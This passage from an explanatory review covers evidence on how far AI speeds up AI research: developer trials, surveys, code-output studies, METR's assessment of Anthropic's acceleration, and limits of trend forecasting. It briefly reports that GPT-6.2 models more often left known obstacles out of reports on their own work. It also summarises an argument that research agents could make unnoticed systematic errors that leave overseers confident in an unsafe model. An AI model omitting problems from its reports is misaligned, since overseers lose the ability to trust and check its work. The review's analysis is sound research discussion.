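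A study from the following month, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program had agents correct bad behaviour in a language model. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into ignoring its rules. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data, post-trained the model, and tried to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability.

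The agents' best method significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure. The improvement also appeared on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents worked on.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the agents' best. When Chen and colleagues had the agents start from the researchers' ideas, the agents did no better than with their own ideas.

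The contest favored the agents, because each researcher produced a method in one attempt, while the agents could propose a method, see its scores and try again. The comparisons of program search with repeated sampling showed that picking the best of many attempts works well even when the proposer is weak. A person with the same number of trials might have caught up. But the agents' ability to run that many trials is still an advantage, and a company that wants a less sycophantic model has little reason to care whether the improvement came from better ideas or more attempts.

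The result is consistent with the failures on the two NeurIPS questions. People had already identified the ten problems and built benchmarks that measure them, which is why the title calls these problems "well-characterized" failures. The agents could therefore search for a higher score. The agents given the NeurIPS questions had no such guide, because nobody could score their understanding.

Other alignment problems may never have such a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe. The main risk it describes is that agents could, without any intent to deceive, make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors notice, leaving a company confident in an unsafe model. The paper presents an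 argument rather than measurements, but OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 give it some support. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their own work. Such an omission does little harm in a kernel task, where a timer measures the result, but in open-ended research people may have little except the report to judge the work by.

### Executing research and choosing it

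Agents have clearly become much better at executing research. In 2025, the best agents earned about a fifth of the credit for reproducing papers when given the method. By the middle of 2026, agents could do all the engineering for two new projects. These tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but it is consistent with the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's training code.

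There is much less evidence about how well AI systems choose what to study and which experiments to run. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than both models in the shadow evaluations and may well be better at this. Its High rating is weak evidence either way, because a research engineer's assistant carries out other people's plans, and four of the five evaluations reward the model for getting a better number on a task that somebody else defined. Internal Research Debugging comes closest to testing judgement, because the model has to think of several possible reasons why an experiment failed and work out which of them fits the logs. But the model is still given the failed experiment. Repeating the shadow evaluations with newer models and many more unpublished papers would test the choice of questions and experiments directly.

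If people still have to choose what to try, Amdahl's law limits how much automated execution can speed up research. A researcher who spends three days out of five on engineering could work at most 2.5 times as fast if agents did all of it instantly, and less if the experiments take time to run.

When tests are cheap, an agent can partly make up for poor judgement by running many of them, as in program search. Human suggestions about where to start may then add nothing, as Chen and colleagues found. But a company can afford only a few of the largest training runs, so it has to choose them well. Agents like those tested so far should therefore greatly speed up work on kernels, post-training and small models, but have much less effect on decisions about the largest training runs.

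## Trials and surveys of people who work with coding systems

Researchers also study people at work because benchmark scores do not measure how much time AI saves its users. Their estimates range from a slowdown to a threefold speed-up, partly because AI tools have improved quickly and partly because the studies use different methods. Some time tasks, some count code or finished software, and others ask people for their opinion.

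In an early trial, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a small web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, were 56% faster. The task was an easy case because a web server is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in a language model's training data. It also differs from the daily work of most programmers, who mainly change large existing programs.

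### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of AI on ordinary programming work. Sixteen open-source developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. These projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

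A coin flip decided which tasks allowed AI, so the two groups should have been about equally hard, and the researchers used the forecasts to correct for any remaining difference. The developers also had to define each task before the coin flip, which matters because AI can lead a programmer to produce more lines or changes without getting any more work done.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%. The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

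Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. They caution that the same AI tools may have saved time on small, new or unfamiliar projects.

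### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten returning developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The raw results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggest that AI had become more useful. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

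METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

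METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people stay away. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

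This problem will get worse as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without costs $100 if AI is allowed and $1,000 if it isn't. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, set tasks required of every developer, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part.

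Trials also take months to plan, run and analyse, and AI developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. Apart from METR's own two trials, the most relevant experiments mostly used data from 2024 or earlier.

### What people say about their own work

Surveys are quicker and cheaper to run than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work was with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

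Coding systems can increase people's speed more than the value of their work, because people take on new tasks when those tasks become quick. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast. But if the project hardly needed the dashboard, and the researcher would never have built it by hand, the hour added little value. The increase in value is more relevant to AI progress.

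There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people reported a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

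Surveys ask people to imagine how the past month would have gone without AI, while trials measure work they did without it. Becker and colleagues did both with the same developers, whose estimates of AI's effect were wrong by about 40 percentage points. A survey alone could not have revealed this error, because the developers consistently believed that AI was helping. Subtracting 40 points from every later survey would be a mistake, though, because the tools and people's experience with them have changed.

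### From code to finished software

Researchers can avoid both problems by analysing records of what programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before the author merges it.

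The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase could have had causes other than AI, such as pressure to meet the target. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, estimated average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute some of the gains from AI to general changes over time.

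The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But reviewers struggled to keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this crude measure could miss many defects.

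The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was much larger in newer code (44%) than in projects begun before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). This difference is consistent with the slowdown in METR's first trial, which covered only large, mature projects.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before the newest tools could have affected the comparison. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. But the number of projects that people worked on rose by 50%, and the number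 of releases, the packaged versions that users install, rose by only 30%.

The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete and interactive agents 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
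| Releases | +10% | +20% |

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and the packaging tool Docker raised commits by 23%, far less than the agents did. The data leave out private company software, and part of the rise in lines of code may only mean that AI writes longer code.

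The number of new apps rose after mid-2025 in three of four large software marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them.

The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grew over time. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, which looks like learning. But new models came out during the same months, and the researchers could not separate their effect from that of learning. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, saw no such rise. If better models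 are the main cause, future gains could arrive soon after each release, without a long period of learning.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law explains why a large gain in coding can produce a small gain overall. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 80 are coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

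The other work can also grow. If people need an extra 20 hours to review what the AI wrote, the same project takes 48 hours and is only 2.1 times as fast. A company can remove some of that work by having AI do the review, as He and colleagues' company did, but then it depends on the AI reviewer to catch mistakes.

Amdahl's law assumes that people spend the time they save on the rest of the job, but Demirer and colleagues consider what happens if human effort at each later stage stays fixed. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. In their model, if 1% more code initially raises output at the next stage by 0.5%, even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

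### Inferring research speed from lines of code

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this probably means coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps only with the code. It calculates the value of research by multiplying the amount of code by the amount of other work and taking the square root of the product. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, value rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

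The overall gain hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If the elasticity of substitution is ½, researchers respond to faster coding by spending only 17% of their time on it. An eightfold rise in total code then requires them to code 23 times as fast, and they have much more time for everything else. If the elasticity is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. The overall gain is 2.75 times in the first case and 2.91 in the second. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with routine code than with important code, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

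These calculations assume that a new line of code is as useful as an old one of the same kind, and that researchers divide their time in the way that helps their research most. Kwa accepts that both assumptions could fail. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, which he estimates is the middle of that range, the gain falls to about 2. Researchers may also write barely useful code because doing so has become easy or because it is fun.

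Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush says the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8 if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of the code has very little value. Researchers would then be about 1.6 times as productive by Kwa's simplest formula.

The GitHub data give Rush's doubts some support. Developers who adopted interactive agents also changed about eight times as many lines of code, but their releases rose by only 20%. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic counts only merged code, releases can come long after the code is written, and Demirer and colleagues give occasional programmers the same weight as busy ones. Still, an eightfold rise in code can come with a much smaller rise in finished work, so a gain of less than 2x at Anthropic seems more likely than Kwa allows.

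Even at his higher figure, AI progress would be less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, under which making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast if computing power stays the same. With Rush's figures, the result is about 1.3 times.

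## Measurements of the pace of progress inside AI companies

Estimating progress from lines of code requires a formula that converts one into the other. An AI company can measure its progress more directly, because it can test every model it trains, including those it never releases. For years, the only such figures came from the companies themselves. In November 2026, METR published an outside investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

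### AI's share of the code and the research

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. Google researchers had reported a higher share, about half, in June 2024, but they counted only characters that engineers typed or accepted in the code editor, excluding pasted text. Figures for "AI-written code" from two companies may differ just as much because the companies count it differently.

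Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that this figure is self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published it days after filing to sell shares to the public.

The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much more a company produces. If AI writes 80% of the code, total output is five times as high if engineers write as much as they used to, but unchanged if they write only a fifth as much. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. If engineers had kept writing the same amount themselves, that rise would put AI's share at 87.5%, which fits Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%". But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

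Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the index at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so errors in their judgement could affect the trend.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), so an index of 26% doesn't mean that research is 26% faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude leads a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

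OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. So the success rate on long tasks overstates how much agents do alone, and the time people spend intervening reduces the time saved.

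### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

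The data covered far more than outsiders normally see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data, which includes training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and surveys of staff. METR also saw test results for three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these are called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

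METR still depended on Anthropic for all of this. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and did some of the analysis, and the company refused a few requests. It also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

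Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's word for the most important points.

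METR did not expect this result, and that counts in its favour. Its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, explains that a large acceleration would be surprising because, with diminishing returns and heavy dependence on growing compute, some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast. After seeing the evidence, most of the project's staff came to believe in the acceleration, though they still disagreed among themselves.

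### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To calculate the original ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results, and C, after rescaling, becomes the model's index. Any model's index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks and which other models are in the data.

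METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For scale, Anthropic's own fit to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26 points a year.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The table compares the main figures.

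| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, AECI with the newest internal models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 possible) |

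Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes the newest unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that its rate didn't change. Outsiders therefore can't confirm a lasting acceleration with their own tests, at least until Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4 or something as capable.

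METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparing its models with theirs understates Anthropic's progress. METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks. It is less certain how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work, such as choosing a research question, where the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

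### Computing power, AI and other causes

Anthropic trains its models with more and more computing power, but this alone would not make the index rise faster each year. If training compute quadruples every year and each doubling adds the same number of points to the index, compute adds the same number of points each year. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it were growing faster than it used to. METR examined Anthropic's records of training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

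This means that everything other than compute sped up by more than the headline figure. If compute and better methods had each supplied half of the old pace, compute would still supply 0.5, and methods would have to supply 1.4 to reach 1.9, which is 2.8 times as much as before. The 50–50 split is only an example, but on any split the contribution from everything other than compute must have more than doubled, unless compute had contributed almost nothing, in which case it must have nearly doubled.

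However, METR's conclusion is about training compute. A company can also speed up its research by running more experiments, and the published summary doesn't rule that out as a cause.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and other causes alone to about 1.2 times. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the total, the pace from AI alone would be 1.2 to 2.6 times its earlier level.

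These figures use March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI then, so the effect of AI compared with having none is larger. But the calculation also treats the 80% share as known, while METR calls it substantially uncertain. If the share were just over half, AI alone would give a factor of about 1.5.

METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. This is consistent with the timing of changes in Anthropic's merged code per engineer, which rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code, and more steeply in 2026, when models could work for longer without help. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a round of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.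 Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so readers can't tell how METR ruled out a breakthrough with lasting effects.

The most dramatic evidence, which is also the weakest, comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company.

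Even if the pace of progress rose only with the square root of productivity, a 12-fold productivity gain would make progress about 3.5 times as fast as without AI, well above METR's estimate. The technical workers in METR's survey reported much smaller gains. They said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later.

Anthropic's earlier figure of 4 times prompted a similar argument. If the figure were literally true, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. Redwood considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Staff who answer a quick poll are probably thinking of tasks that AI does well, not their whole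 job.

### One jump or a faster pace

A single good model can make a company's progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a company's index rises by 14 points a year, jumps once by 6 points, and then resumes its old pace. Measured from just before the jump, the index gains 7 + 6 = 13 points in half a year, a rate of 26 a year, or 1.9 times the old pace. Over a full year it gains 20 points, or 1.4 times the old pace, and over two years the ratio falls to 1.2. An analyst who measures from just after the jump finds no acceleration.

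In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend by Anthropic's calculation, equal to five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only 1.0 point above it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration at that point ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times, and raises the possibility that extra compute or tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks might explain the jump. METR's work addresses the doubt about compute much better than the doubt about tuning.

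By October METR had a full year of data. A single jump would have to be more than 12 points to produce a ratio of 1.9 over a year. That is twice the size of the jump at Mythos Preview, so that model alone can't account for the result. But if analysts choose October 2025 as the starting date because the line appears to bend there, they will tend to overestimate the bend, and a confidence interval that takes the date as given will be too narrow.

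METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the new pace is 26 points a year, it is 1.9 times an old pace of 13.6 but only 1.4 times a more normal pace of 18. However, METR also says it may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and it has evidence that AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities.

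### The public index and catching up

The public ECI shows no such acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the best score by any company has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026, the rate was about 16 points a year. If Anthropic's experience were typical, the public index should have risen at nearly twice its old rate for most of that time.

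Part of the difference may come from the tests. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation, but his best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's index. He would give AECI more weight, since a feedback loop in AI research needs coding agents. That is reasonable, but AECI could also accelerate because Anthropic trains hard on those tasks.

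The choice of test made a similar difference in earlier work by Epoch AI. It found that progress accelerated on three measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, an index from a benchmark called WeirdML V2. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions.

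Unreleased models may explain more of the gap. The public index leaves out Models 2 to 4, and presumably comparable models at other companies. METR's data end in October with a model that had just finished training, while public scores lag by the time each company takes to release its models. But a constant delay would only postpone the bend in the public index, so the scores of models released in 2027 will be a useful check on METR's finding.

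The remaining possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's comment thread that began in 2024, looks at each company's public scores separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new level. Anthropic's rate did not change that year, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's doubling may therefore have come from the same improvement in training, made a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

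This objection is serious because it weakens the argument that a breakthrough could not have kept progress fast for a whole year. On nostalgebraist's reading, one change in training methods did that at OpenAI. This reading fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It also fits the steady public index, since the lead passed from one company to the other without the leading score speeding up twice.

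The objection explains later results less well. Once a company has caught up with its rivals, its growth rate should no longer exceed theirs unless its methods are better. By most accounts of the spring, Mythos Preview was above the pace of Anthropic's new competitors, and METR's estimate rose when it added still newer models. Unlike nostalgebraist, METR also saw internal records of where the improvements came from. The public evidence fits both a late improvement in training and a growing contribution from AI, and Anthropic removed most of the records that might distinguish between them.

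Evidence from OpenAI is also inconclusive. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models' general scores kept rising. If he is right, better benchmark scores were not leading to gains in research at OpenAI. METR examined only Anthropic, and a similar investigation of OpenAI would show whether the two companies differ.

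### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set itself a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, which Rodriguez describes as the point where the company makes two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

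Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company had become less confident in this assessment, partly because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). Once a model has nearly mastered a test, the test can't measure much further improvement.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded overall that the public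 report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, went further and said that they appeared to have crossed it.

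Much of the disagreement is about what has to double. If the threshold refers to the company's total pace, METR's estimates of 1.9 and "about 2" put Anthropic almost exactly on it. If only the part due to AI counts, the figure is about 1.7, and Anthropic is probably still below the threshold. If the comparison is with how fast Anthropic would be moving now without the added help from AI, the figure is 1.9 divided by 1.2, or about 1.6, plus whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025.

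None of these figures is accurate enough to show which side of 2 the company is on. METR would not be surprised by a total of 1.3 or 3, and the range for AI's part is at least as wide. Because the threshold is meant to give early warning, this uncertainty is a reason to have the precautions ready before the best estimate reaches 2. McCandlish, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions, says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

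## What trend extrapolation can and cannot predict

A company has to forecast the pace of its research if it wants its precautions ready before AI doubles that pace. Most forecasters extend the trend in past results. Their forecasts can be accurate even when nobody knows which discoveries will continue the trend, but a discovery that changes the pace of all later research can make them useless.

### Many small gains and a few large ones

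The NanoGPT speedrun is a good example of overall progress being easier to predict than the individual steps behind it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4.4% per step. Nobody could have listed those steps in advance. Two of the most active contributors told METR that most of the work had gone into ideas that failed.

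Suppose a forecaster had known only the number of steps (82), the average gain per step, and the typical difference between a single gain and that average, which was as large as the average itself. A forecast of any one step would have been nearly useless. But if the steps are independent, large and small gains partly cancel, and the typical error in the total number of doublings is 1/√82, or about 11%. The forecaster would have expected a total speed-up of roughly 22 to 49 times.

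In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI found a similar pattern in test scores. He used the results of smaller models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much computation. His average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a collection of tasks and 18 points for individual tasks.

Errors cancel in this way only if the gains are independent and none is much larger than the rest. Algorithmic progress may not meet the second condition, since two changes accounted for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Gains are also not independent when one surprise, such as in-context learning, leads to many others. A trend can stay smooth through such surprises if another of its causes, such as spending on computers, grows steadily, but it will then speed up or slow down when growth in that spending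 does.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can predict the course of history. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) is roughly this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

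Popper defended the second premise by pointing out that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who had predicted the transformer in 2015 in enough detail to build one would have invented it then. He thought that a computer, likewise, could not predict its own future results before producing them.

Popper's argument that we cannot predict future knowledge is convincing about the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes predict their rate. For example, someone can forecast that reaching a given score will take half as much computation a year from now without knowing how to achieve this. A life insurer likewise predicts how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, but he warned that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Even a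 trend that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade.

The reply to Popper fails when the content of a discovery changes the rate of later discoveries. A slightly faster kernel hardly affects how soon the next discovery comes, but a method that made agents good at choosing experiments could bring every later discovery forward. Forecasting the pace after that would require knowing in advance how well the method will work, which is impossible by Popper's second premise.

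### How METR calculates a time horizon

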